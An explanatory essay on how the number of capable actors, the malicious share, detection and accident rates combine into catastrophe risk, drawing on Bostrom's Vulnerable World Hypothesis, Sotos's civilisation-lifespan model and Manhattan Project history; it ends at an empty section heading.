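# How the number of capable actors and the share of malicious ones determine catastrophe risk

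## What is being counted, and how the numbers combine

Some catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear terrorism, begin with a decision or mistake by a particular person or organisation. To estimate how likely such an event is, analysts usually count the people, groups or states that could cause it, guess what fraction would do so on purpose, allow for accidents among the rest, and multiply. Studies of biosecurity, terrorism and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use much the same arithmetic, under different names and with very different inputs.

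The arithmetic matters most when a dangerous project starts to need fewer resources. If it takes the budget, staff and factories of a national weapons programme, only a few governments can attempt it, and other governments will probably notice. Once a small team with ordinary equipment can get the same result, thousands of teams can attempt it and hardly anybody will notice. Even if each team is far less likely than the national programme to cause a disaster, the teams together may be the larger danger. The philosopher Bostrom imagined an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where anyone could build an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

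### The quantities

A project is accessible if it takes so little money, skill and equipment that many actors could attempt it and others would find it hard to notice. A capable actor is a person, group, laboratory, company or state that could carry out a given catastrophic project if it tried. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) counts only those who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it. Designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but by his count only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with such weapons.

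Five inputs are enough for the whole calculation. All of them refer to a fixed period, usually a year.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | capable actors | how many could carry the project through | 10,000 |
| m | malicious share | fraction of capable actors who would try to cause the catastrophe on purpose in the period | 1 in 1,000 |
| d | detection rate | fraction of malicious attempts that others discover and stop in time | 50% |
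| s | success probability | chance that a malicious attempt succeeds if nobody stops it | 1% |
| a | accident probability | chance that a capable actor who is not malicious causes the catastrophe by mistake in the period | 1 in a million |

The malicious share, m, includes only people who act on their malice, so it excludes someone who hates humanity but never acts on it. It also excludes careless people, however reckless, because their risk goes into a. Analysts can choose, to some extent, whether to account for lack of skill in n or in s. One analyst may count 10,000 actors with a 1% chance of success and another may count 100,000 with a 0.1% chance, and the malicious part of the risk comes out the same. But leaving unskilled people out of n and then lowering s because most people are unskilled is an error, since it discounts for lack of skill twice.

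Now draw one actor at random from the pool. With probability m the actor is malicious, and must then escape detection (1 − d) and succeed (s). With probability 1 − m the actor means no harm and may still have an accident. The per-actor risk, the probability that one given actor causes the catastrophe on purpose or by accident, is therefore

p = m · s · (1 − d) + (1 − m) · a

The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one actor causes the catastrophe. It is easiest to reach from the other side. One actor gets through the period without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, meaning that whether one causes a catastrophe tells us nothing about whether another will, all n of them get through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

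aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sotos uses this formula with a single yearly probability for each actor and multiplies the number of actors by the number of years in the exponent. So ten years with 10,000 actors carry the same risk as one year with 100,000.

When n · p is small, it closely approximates the aggregate risk. It is slightly too high because adding up the individual risks double-counts cases in which two actors both cause a catastrophe, an overlap that the exact formula removes. The overlap is roughly half the square of n · p. If n · p is 0.06, the overlap is 0.0018, which is too small to matter given how uncertain the inputs are. The approximation becomes less accurate as n · p grows. At n · p = 1 the aggregate risk is 63%, and at n · p = 3 it is 95%. n · p is the expected number of catastrophes, so it can exceed one.

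### How many small risks equal a large one

Suppose that one expensive project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and each cheap project carries 0.1%. If the cheap projects are independent, 100 of them carry a combined risk of 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% you get by adding their risks. The break-even number is ln(0.9) / ln(0.999), or about 105.3, so it takes 106 cheap projects to match the expensive one.

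Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, generalises this into a conversion rule in which an actor with k times the ordinary risk counts as k ordinary actors. An actor with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation therefore counts as 50,000 actors with a chance of one in a million each. The rule relies on the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is about 5% off at p = 0.1, with the error shrinking quickly as p falls. The gap between 100 and 105.3 is this same 5%. Sotos also infers that the technology with the largest number of capable actors dominates the total risk, but that follows only if actors in every class carry similar risks. For example, two heads of state at 1% each add more risk than 10,000 scientists at one in a million each.

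A risk of 0.1% per project is high, though, for an actor we know nothing about. With the values in the table above, p is about 6 in a million, and it would take about 17,600 capable actors to produce the same 10% risk as the single project.

### Malice and accident

With those values and a pool of 10,000, the expected number of malicious actors is ten. Detection stops half of them. The remaining five each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which adds up to 5%. The 9,990 other actors, at one in a million each, add about 1%. The sum is 6%, but the aggregate risk is 5.8% because the sum double-counts cases in which more than one actor would cause a catastrophe. Changing one input at a time by a factor of ten gives the following results.

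| Input | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors, n | 0.6% | 45% |
| Malicious share, m | 1.5% | 40% |
| Success probability, s | 1.5% | 40% |
| Share of attempts that escape detection, 1 − d | 1.5% | impossible; no detection at all gives 10.4% |
| Accident probability, a | 5.0% | 13.9% |

The number of actors has the strongest effect because it multiplies both kinds of risk. But ten times as many actors produce a total risk of 45%, rather than the 58% that simple multiplication would give, because each new actor adds to the total only in cases where no other actor causes a catastrophe.

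Changes in detection affect risk less evenly than changes in the other inputs. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 95% reduces the malicious part of the risk as much as removing nine out of ten attackers. If detection starts at 50%, losing it altogether only doubles the malicious part. The increase is much larger for a society that relies on 95% detection. If the project becomes cheap enough to hide completely, that society's aggregate risk rises from 1.5% to 10.4% with no additional attackers.

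As long as malice is the dominant source of risk, the risk depends on n and m only through their product, the expected number of malicious capable actors. A pool of 10,000 with a malicious share of 1 in 1,000 and a pool of 100,000 with a share of 1 in 10,000 each contain ten malicious actors on average. A tiny malicious share that is harmless in a small pool can therefore be intolerable in a large one. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would do so, having a handful of actors with that ability would not be very alarming. Among a billion people, the same share would mean a thousand attackers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred.

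The number of accidents depends only on the size of the pool. In the pool of 100,000 with its ten attackers, the malicious part stays at 5%, but accidents now contribute 10%, so the total risk is 13.9% instead of 5.8%. Safer procedures would reduce the accident part, which is now the larger one, but background checks would do little about it. Because accidents depend on the size of the pool, analysts who study laboratories state accident rates per laboratory-year (one laboratory operating for one year) and multiply by the number of laboratories and years, without considering motive.

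Sotos uses a single probability that covers every reason an actor might cause a catastrophe, "intended or not", from hatred to ineptitude. This is adequate for calculating a total, but less helpful for working out what happens when the pool grows or the screening improves, because deliberate and accidental catastrophes respond differently to those changes. Bostrom puts accidents in a separate category, for technologies with a hidden risk that even well-coordinated and well-meaning actors would decide to use because they mistakenly believe the benefits exceed the costs.

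A new tool can change several inputs at once. Uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success from using a tool such as an AI model, raises s for actors who were already capable. It also brings others above the threshold, which increases n. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, may also lower d, because the developer cannot notice an attempt.

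### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The calculation so far rests on four assumptions, some more dangerous than others: the malicious share stays fixed as the pool grows, every actor poses the same risk, every success is equally harmful, and the actors are independent.

Assuming a fixed malicious share is convenient but probably wrong, because newcomers to the pool differ from those already in it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts the share of people who would try to make a virus in a given year at about 0.3 per million for those with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million for those with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and 0.01 per million for everyone else. If these rates are right and a pool of biology doctorates grows tenfold by admitting science graduates, the expected number of attackers rises by a factor of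 1.9, rather than the factor of ten that a fixed share would give. Assuming a fixed share can also underestimate the number of attackers. While only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use a technology, employers can screen them, as Bostrom suggests, so this small pool may well have a lower malicious share than the public that later gains access.

Of the formula's assumptions, equal risk for every actor usually causes the least error, although it sounds the crudest. It is false in the example, where about ten actors are dangerous and the others are nearly harmless, but calculating the two groups separately gives the same 5.8%. Sotos notes that, for a given average, unequal risks always make survival less likely than equal ones, but the difference is negligible until somebody's risk becomes large. If one actor out of 10,000 is certain to cause the catastrophe and the rest never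 would, the average risk is 1 in 10,000 and the formula gives 63%, but the true probability is 100%.

Unequal harm is harder to account for, because the formula registers only whether a catastrophe happens. A technology that lets one attacker destroy a city can have the same n, m and s as one that lets one attacker kill billions. For Bostrom, the more destructive a single incident is, the less easy it needs to be before civilisation is in danger. Halving m in the worked example lowers the aggregate risk from 5.8% to 3.4%, but Bostrom thinks halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. He treats the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation as unknown, and spreads his guess about evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving a quantity moves it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, a tenth of a range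 three orders wide or a twentieth of a range six orders wide. Over most of that range, either half the attackers would still be enough or even all of them would be too few, so halving their number changes nothing. The worked example has no such threshold, so removing any attacker lowers the risk a little.

The comparison between one project and many depends most on whether the projects fail independently. Suppose all 106 cheap projects follow the same procedure, and catastrophe can only come from a flaw in that procedure, which has a 0.1% chance of existing. Every project would fail if the flaw existed, and none would otherwise. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 0.1%, the same as for a single project, and adding more projects of the same kind would never raise it to the expensive project's 10%.

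Most real cases presumably lie between fully shared and fully independent risk. Reliability engineers face the same problem in nuclear power plants, where one cause can disable several backup systems together, and they handle it by assigning part of the failure rate to common causes. If half of each cheap project's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from independent causes, 106 projects carry an aggregate risk of 5.2%, and it takes 210 to match the expensive project's risk.

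The expected number of catastrophes is 0.106 in all these cases. With independent projects, this comes mainly from a 10% chance of a single catastrophe, whereas with a fully shared cause it comes from a 0.1% chance of 106 at once. If each catastrophe kills a different million people, the expected death toll is 106,000 either way. But if one catastrophe is enough to end civilisation, that outcome is a hundred times more likely with independent projects.

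Imitation also makes attacks depend on one another, but in a different way. Bostrom expects a first attack to make others who might be tempted more aware of the same act. These copycats add to the number of catastrophes but do not change the probability of the first, so a calculation like Sotos's, which stops at the first event, leaves them out.

Actors can be independent of one another even when a rate that applies to all of them is uncertain. Counting more actors does not average out this shared uncertainty. If an estimate is based on a malicious share of 1 in 1,000 and the true share is 1 in 100,000, the estimate is wrong for all 10,000 actors, and adding more would not correct it.

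## Bostrom's cheap atomic bomb and the Manhattan Project

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom changes only that fact, supposing that people could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and asks what anyone could then have done about it.

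Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. To persuade them not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further. If he and Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt to ban all nuclear physics, the expelled students would have wondered what was so dangerous. Some would have worked it out, and some of those would have told their friends to impress them. Scientists abroad would have discovered the idea independently.

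Confiscating the ingredients would not have worked much better. A government can seize batteries and stop glass production, but no modern society can do without metal, and broken glass would remain available for years. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities and the police execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is able to build another bomb. The survivors would still remember how to build one, and the danger would return as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and electricity.

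### What the real bomb took

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the cost of the American bomb at $2 billion at the time, or around $30 billion in 2012 dollars, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. The money paid for four devices, one of which the Americans never used, at an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The United States had to spend most of the money before anyone knew that the bomb would work. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, eleven months before the first test, according to figures from Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article.

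More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, points out that the supply of fissile material also determined when the bombs were dropped. Energy, by contrast, is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000, and that a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs about $8,000 per kilotonne. If another process had avoided the need for scarce material, the cost of energy would not have kept bombs expensive.

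The project began as little more than a theory on paper and had 125,310 employees 22 months later. Because turnover was high (a fifth of the construction force at Hanford left in an average month), the total number who took part was much larger. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or about one American in 250, and cites a figure of 600,000 for the Soviet project. A popular history, Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, repeats an estimate that the American project was using over half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943.

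Yet the project was less visible than its size would suggest. According to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge had 75,000 residents by the end of the war and Hanford had 50,000, but neither appeared on maps, and most workers did not know what they were making. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, Americans were astounded to learn of a secret enterprise comparable to the US car industry in plant, payroll and workforce.

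Soviet spies found out about the Manhattan Project, but their government could not stop it, so the project would count as undetected in the risk formula. The US government helped hide the work, whereas a terrorist group building its own Oak Ridge would have to hide it from a government whose police could close the site. High cost therefore keeps private groups out because they can neither pay for such a plant nor conceal it. For a large state, the main obstacle is paying for it.

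Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom knows of no non-state actor believed to have had them. The number of people who could fire one is larger and less certain. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that American presidents delegated launch authority several ranks down for much of the Cold War. He also reports that during the August 1991 coup, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. Given these examples, Sotos's count of two people who could end civilisation with such weapons looks low.

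### The people who would use it

The cheap bomb illustrates Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. If technology keeps developing, he suggests, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

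The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. Governments cannot watch their citizens closely enough to be sure of stopping a small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Actors also have the full range of human motives. Most care a good deal about money, status or comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

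The cheap bomb belongs to Bostrom's Type-1 class: technologies so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. Such a technology can bring down civilisation even if the great majority of people behave well. Other classes involve ordinary motives, as when an attacker would gain from a surprise nuclear strike or billions of people each gain a little by polluting.

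Bostrom argues that a large population will always include someone who would want to destroy a city, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers, given some small but appreciable chance that a randomly chosen person would want to do so. If the chance is one in a million, a group of ten million almost certainly contains such a person. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed chance. If it were one in 100 billion, the probability that anyone alive today would want to destroy a city would be only about 8%.

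Whether the residual is empty is therefore an empirical question. Bostrom mentions the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also mentions hackers who have disabled city services for ransom, though he grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would do this. These cases rule out a share of zero but are little help in estimating its size.

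His examples also fit the definition only loosely. An extortionist who blows up one city may not want civilisation to end, or expect to suffer for the attack. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million would destroy a city. Presumably fewer would knowingly kill everyone, so that figure is probably too high for a weapon that could do so.

The hypothesis is hard to test because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. Nielsen observes that even inventing a cheap means of extinction would not show that disaster was nearly inevitable. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen adds that most people assume the opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, without arguing for it. He thinks our survival so far is weak evidence for it, because nature tries combinations at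 random, whereas people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones.

### More attempts, and fewer of them noticed

In the risk formula, a fall in cost raises n, because more actors can afford the project, and lowers d, because each attempt leaves fewer traces. Suppose a project has 100 capable actors and the police stop 90% of malicious attempts. With a malicious share of 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance of success, the expected number of deliberate catastrophes is 0.0001 a year. Then the price drops, 10,000 actors can attempt the project, and the police stop only half of the malicious attempts. The expected number rises 500-fold, to 0.05 a year. The larger pool accounts for a factor of 100 and the poorer detection for a factor of five, so an analyst who counted only the new actors would underestimate the malicious risk fivefold. Accidents rise a hundredfold, in proportion to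 the number of actors.

Both changes can have the same technical cause. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers because any process that needs less energy or a smaller industrial site weakens the barriers to proliferation. A smaller plant costs less and is easier to overlook.

In the thought experiment, detection is close to hopeless because every house contains the glass, metal and batteries an inspector would look for. A lone builder also has no staff to vet and no colleagues who might inform on him. At Oak Ridge and Hanford, by contrast, the authorities turned away a great many applicants after background checks, Wellerstein notes. But so few workers knew the project's purpose that objections from the staff can't have been much of a safeguard.

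### Many ruined cities or one global disaster

A single ruined city falls far short of Bostrom's threshold, so the probability of at least one success is the wrong quantity for atomic bombs. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. If each bomb killed a million, it would take 1,200 bombs to reach the threshold, though the economic collapse might come sooner. Hundreds of attackers could do this without coordinating.

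Bostrom compares two imaginary projects of equal difficulty, each taking five semi-skilled people a year. The first produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. He thinks that most cities might well escape, and that this might not amount to a civilisational vulnerability. The second produces a disease that kills billions after a single release, and he expects civilisation to last only a few years in that case. If each project succeeds three times per decade on average and the attackers act independently, the probability of at least one success in a decade is 95% for both. The bombs would cause about three terrible attacks in the decade, with a negligible chance of a hundred, whereas a single success with the disease would kill billions.

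For a cheap weapon to devastate civilisation, either harm must add up over a great many attacks or a single attack must have global reach. The first is less certain, because people respond between attacks. In Bostrom's story, after the first few cities are destroyed, governments seize batteries, residents leave urban areas and the public accepts surveillance it would once have refused. These responses reduce the number of capable actors, the share of attempts that succeed or the deaths per bomb. Imitators have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Even so, multiplying the first year's rate of attacks by fifty would be a mistake. If a single attack has global reach, people have no chance to respond in this way, so the outcome depends on the values of n, m and d before the weapon is first used.

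### Policing, and what it might provoke

Bostrom concludes that general protection would require preventive policing good enough to intercept almost any individual or small group. It would also require global governance strong enough to make every state carry out that policing and to stop states from attacking one another. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The political dangers could matter far more than the expense. Despots could use the system to crush rebellion, and majorities could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. If a world government fell into the wrong hands, there would be no rival state to serve as an example of a better way. Bostrom expects that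 after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Because such a system takes years to build and a new weapon might give only days of warning, he sees a case for preparing it in advance, though he does not claim that this case outweighs the objections.

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could come with very strong guarantees of liberty and privacy. He has no design yet, but he is somewhat encouraged that there are obvious improvements to try, since most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives.

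Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković complains that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual or how they came to be in it. People enter and leave the group, so it should not be treated as fixed. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of its members. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

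If Ćirković is right, surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism raises the malicious share, m, as well as the detection rate, d. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% cuts the share of attempts that escape by a factor of five, so the number of attackers would have to grow fivefold to cancel the gain. Ćirković gives no evidence of an effect that large. His main case is fictional, and by his own account the heroine's chief collaborator came to the same cause through radical ecology. Still, the mechanism is plausible enough that anyone who assumes a fixed malicious share is probably overstating the benefit of surveillance.

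Ćirković recommends deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements. Bostrom expects that reducing the number of malicious actors would help little, since a single remaining attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ćirković answers that having fewer of them would at least delay a catastrophe, and that even easy mass destruction probably requires some minimum number of actors working together. This second claim is doubtful for both bombs and disease, since bombers could act separately and a disease attack needs only one team.

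His other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can identify the dangerous ones and steer research away from them. An example of Nielsen's suggests why such a map could itself be dangerous. He imagines a planet with sands of magnesium and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where fire is practically unknown. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a blaze that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if such a planet is possible, only its inhabitants' ignorance protects it, and anyone who read a map detailed enough to warn them would also learn how to start the fire.

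### Defences that arrive in time

How dangerous a discovery is depends partly on what else people have invented. Nielsen remarks that fire is a much smaller threat where there are fire-resistant materials, firefighting equipment and suitable laws, and whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on the population's immunity. Defences like these reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, or the harm if it does, even if n and m stay the same. Bostrom allows for this by describing vulnerabilities as opening and closing. The danger from cheap bombs begins when someone finds the easy method and ends if protection becomes affordable.

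This can support an argument for faster research. Suppose a weapon appears 20 years before its remedy and carries a 5% risk of catastrophe in each of those years. The risk over the 20 years is 64%. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would last ten years and the risk would be 40%. Doing more research in parallel also helps. Suppose ten inventions, including the weapon and the remedy, arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the remedy has a 50% chance of arriving before the weapon. If they arrive five at a time, it has a 72% chance of arriving before the weapon or together with it.

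These calculations assume that a remedy exists. Bostrom suspects that there may be none for nuclear weapons, in which case the gap never closes and faster research only brings the weapon sooner. The calculations also assume that inventing a remedy takes longer than deploying it. Billions of people would have to receive a new vaccine before it protected the world, and a society trying to survive cheap atomic bombs might have to disperse its cities, which would take decades however quickly its scientists worked.

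Bostrom would rather change the order of discoveries by slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research, a policy he calls differential technological development. This requires someone to distinguish the two kinds of research before the results are known. Vaccine research can also make pathogens easier to produce, and a ban broad enough to delay a weapon may also delay defenses against it.

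## Sotos's model of how long a civilisation lasts

The physician John Sotos calculates how long a civilisation would last once mass destruction had become easy, which Bostrom does not do. His model needs only two numbers. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that each of them does so in a given year. They are the n and p of the risk formula.

The model comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. Astronomers use Drake's equation to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out signals, essentially by multiplying the rate at which such civilisations appear by L, the average time they keep transmitting. Sotos proposes that biotechnology could keep L short everywhere, because it may give thousands or millions of individuals the power to end their civilisation, which only a handful of people have held so far.

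### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

If the E actors are independent, the probability that civilisation survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E·y)

The median survival time is the value of y at which C(y) falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln(0.5) / (E · ln(1 − P)). Since ln(0.5) is about −0.7, and ln(1 − P) is very close to −P when P is small,

median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E · P)

The mean lifespan is the area under the survival curve, which is 1 / (−E · ln(1 − P)). This is slightly less than 1 / (E · P), because −ln(1 − P) is slightly larger than P. The mean exceeds the median because a minority of civilisations last a very long time. If E · P is 0.01, for example, half of all civilisations are gone within 69 years, the mean is just under 100 years, and one in twenty reaches 300. The yearly risk is constant, so a civilisation that has survived for a thousand years is no safer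 in the next year than a new one.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, had already made a similar calculation for accidents. If 500 people each had access to a doomsday button, and each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the risk of collapse would be 99% per decade. In Sotos's terms, E is 500, P is about one in a thousand per year, and the median survival time is about 17 months. Torres uses these hypothetical numbers to show how small a group could be fatal if mistakes were common. A realistic estimate requires an actual count of people, which Sotos tried to supply.

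### Counting authors

Sotos took his values of E from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. He found 1,555,661 author names on papers from 2008 to 2015 that PubMed indexes under genetic techniques. Of these, 179,765 appeared on five or more papers, a threshold meant to leave out people with only a passing connection to the field.

The list is only a rough count, even of geneticists. Two researchers called Wei Zhang may share one entry, and a researcher who changes her name may have two. A genetics paper may also list as authors a statistician, a physician who supplied patient samples, and a laboratory head who has not done an experiment for years.

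The larger problem is that Sotos defines E much more strictly than he counts it. Five papers on genetic techniques are no evidence that someone could obtain a weapon that would end civilisation, let alone deliver it. Nobody is known to have had a biological weapon of that kind in 2015, so the true value of E for biotechnology may well have been zero. The list makes more sense as a rough guess at how many people would have the necessary training if the technology ever matured enough for ordinary professional training to suffice.

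Read that way, the count could also be too low, because it leaves out technicians, students, and the staff of companies and military laboratories who do not publish. If the work became easy enough for amateurs, the count would leave out nearly everyone capable of it. But if the project needed a team of ten, 179,765 authors could form at most about 18,000 separate teams, and E would shrink by a factor of ten.

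The answer depends only on the product of E and P, so the same percentage error in either one changes it equally. The table gives the median survival time for both of Sotos's lists and for a hypothetical case in which only one in a hundred people on the shorter list has the full capability.

| P, per actor per year | E = 1,555,661 | E = 179,765 | E = 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5 months | 3.9 years | 390 years |
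| 1 in 10 million | 4.5 years | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 45 years | 390 years | 39,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 450 years | 3,900 years | 390,000 years |

### The number without data

Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even for optimistic values of P. Whether this is right depends on which values count as optimistic. With the shorter list, the median stays below a thousand years only if P is higher than about 1 in 260 million. If P is one in a billion, the longer list still gives centuries, but the shorter one gives almost four thousand years. None of these values of P is based on data, and the choice among them determines whether the model predicts an urgent danger or a distant one.

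When converting the share of people willing to attack into a yearly rate of successful attacks, it is easy to be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more without noticing. Bostrom's suggestion is that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction. If exactly one in a million is used as the yearly rate, the median lifespan is 3.9 years with the shorter list. But a willing person might wait decades for an opportunity. Spread over a career of 40 years, one in a million becomes 1 in 40 million per year, and the median rises to about 150 years. If also only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the median is about 15,000 years.

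Experience has hardly narrowed the range for P. If all 179,765 authors had been able to end civilisation throughout the list's eight years, the chance of getting through those years unharmed would have been 87% with P at 1 in 10 million and 99.9% with P at one in a billion. Survival was likely either way, so it is weak evidence about which value is correct, and it is weaker still because nobody would be here to do the calculation if civilisation had ended.

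Torres objects that scholars of existential risk have paid far more attention to weapons than to the people who might use them, and compares two imagined worlds. In the first, nearly everyone has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon, but they are all pacifists. In the second, a quarter of the population has access to a single weapon, and everyone is a psychopath. The second world is obviously more dangerous, though it has only about a quarter as many capable actors. Sotos's model allows for this difference through P, but he focused on measuring E because it involved something he could count.

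### Differences between actors and doubt about all of them

A single value of P for 179,765 people is plainly unrealistic. By Sotos's rule that unequal risks always shorten survival, it makes his estimate too hopeful, if anything. For differences between actors the rule is correct. Take two actors whose risks are P + δ and P − δ, where δ is any small number. The chance that neither causes a catastrophe is

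(1 − P − δ)(1 − P + δ) = (1 − P)² − δ²

This is δ² less than the (1 − P)² for two actors with equal risks. The difference is tiny when the risks are around one in ten million.

The rule fails when actors share the same uncertainty, which is hard to avoid here. Nobody knows whether a single pathogen could end civilisation. If biology rules it out, P is zero for every expert, including the most malicious.

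If E is 179,765 and P is known to be 1 in 10 million for everyone, the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − P)^(E·100), or about 83%. If there is instead a 10% chance that P is 1 in a million for everyone and a 90% chance that it is zero, the mean of P is still 1 in 10 million, but the overall risk is only about 10%. This is because catastrophe within the century is practically certain if P is 1 in a million and impossible if P is zero.

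Spreading P has cut the risk from 83% to 10%, the opposite of what Sotos's rule would suggest. The risk falls because his survival formula is curved. Once catastrophe is nearly certain, making P ten times larger can add almost nothing to the risk, while making it ten times smaller can remove most of it. Averaging P before calculating the risk therefore overstates the danger when the doubt is shared.

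The effect does not depend on giving zero such a large weight. Suppose an analyst thinks P is equally likely to be one in 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion. The mean is about 1 in 4.5 million, and using it gives a risk of 98% over a century. Calculating the risk for each value and then averaging the results gives 40%. Most of that 40% comes from the two highest values of P, so the estimate depends mainly on how much probability the analyst gives them.

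The upper limit on the mean lifespan, L < 1 / (E · P), is also guaranteed only when P is known. If P is known to be 1 in 10 million, civilisation lasts less than 56 years on average. If there is a 90% chance that P is zero, the mean lifespan has no upper limit, because this kind of catastrophe never happens when P is zero. The limit is therefore not guaranteed to hold when P is an average of several guesses.

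Over short periods, it hardly matters whether P is known or uncertain. In the first year, the risk is 1.8% with a known P of 1 in 10 million and 1.6% with the uncertain one. The two figures diverge later because years without a catastrophe are evidence of a lower P when P is uncertain, but don't change the estimate when P is known. After ten such years, the probability that the uncertain P is 1 in a million falls from 10% to about 2%.

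A 10% chance of losing civilisation within a century is still unacceptable, but the best response depends on what is uncertain. If P is known and the same for everyone, the obvious remedy is to reduce the number of capable actors. If most of the doubt is about whether the weapon is possible, finding out would be very valuable, although an experiment that settled the question might also create the weapon.

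### People who acquire the means in order to use them

The formula treats E and P as independent, as though people first became capable and some of them then turned out, by chance, to do harm. Sotos recognises an edge case, the person who acquires the capability in order to do harm with it. Each such person adds one to E and also raises the average P, so the two parameters are no longer independent.

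One person who sets out to acquire the weapon can add as much risk as a whole profession. With P at 1 in 10 million, the 179,765 authors together produce 0.018 expected catastrophes a year, or one every 56 years. If one determined person acquired the weapon every 56 years and always caused a catastrophe with it, the total would double, even though E would rise only briefly, from 179,765 to 179,766. A list of everyone in the field would be very little help in estimating this added risk, which depends on how often people set out to acquire the weapon and how many of them succeed.

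Perhaps nobody currently has both the will and the means to destroy the world. *who shapes global risk*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a literature search by Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) for such groups, which found none. Some groups had the motive but generally lacked the capability, though Kallenborn and Ackerman think it plausible that a group with both could appear in future.

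That finding is less comforting for a cheap project than for an expensive one. If some people have the motive and lack only the capability, a fall in cost adds them to the capable actors. Torres makes a similar point about negative utilitarians, who believe that morality consists in minimising suffering. Some versions of the view seem to favour destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer. Its adherents pose no threat while they lack the means, but could become one if small groups could obtain powerful weapons. Torres also argues that most terrorists would not want such a weapon, because an organisation fighting for a territory or a political order needs people to survive in it.

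### Growth and defence

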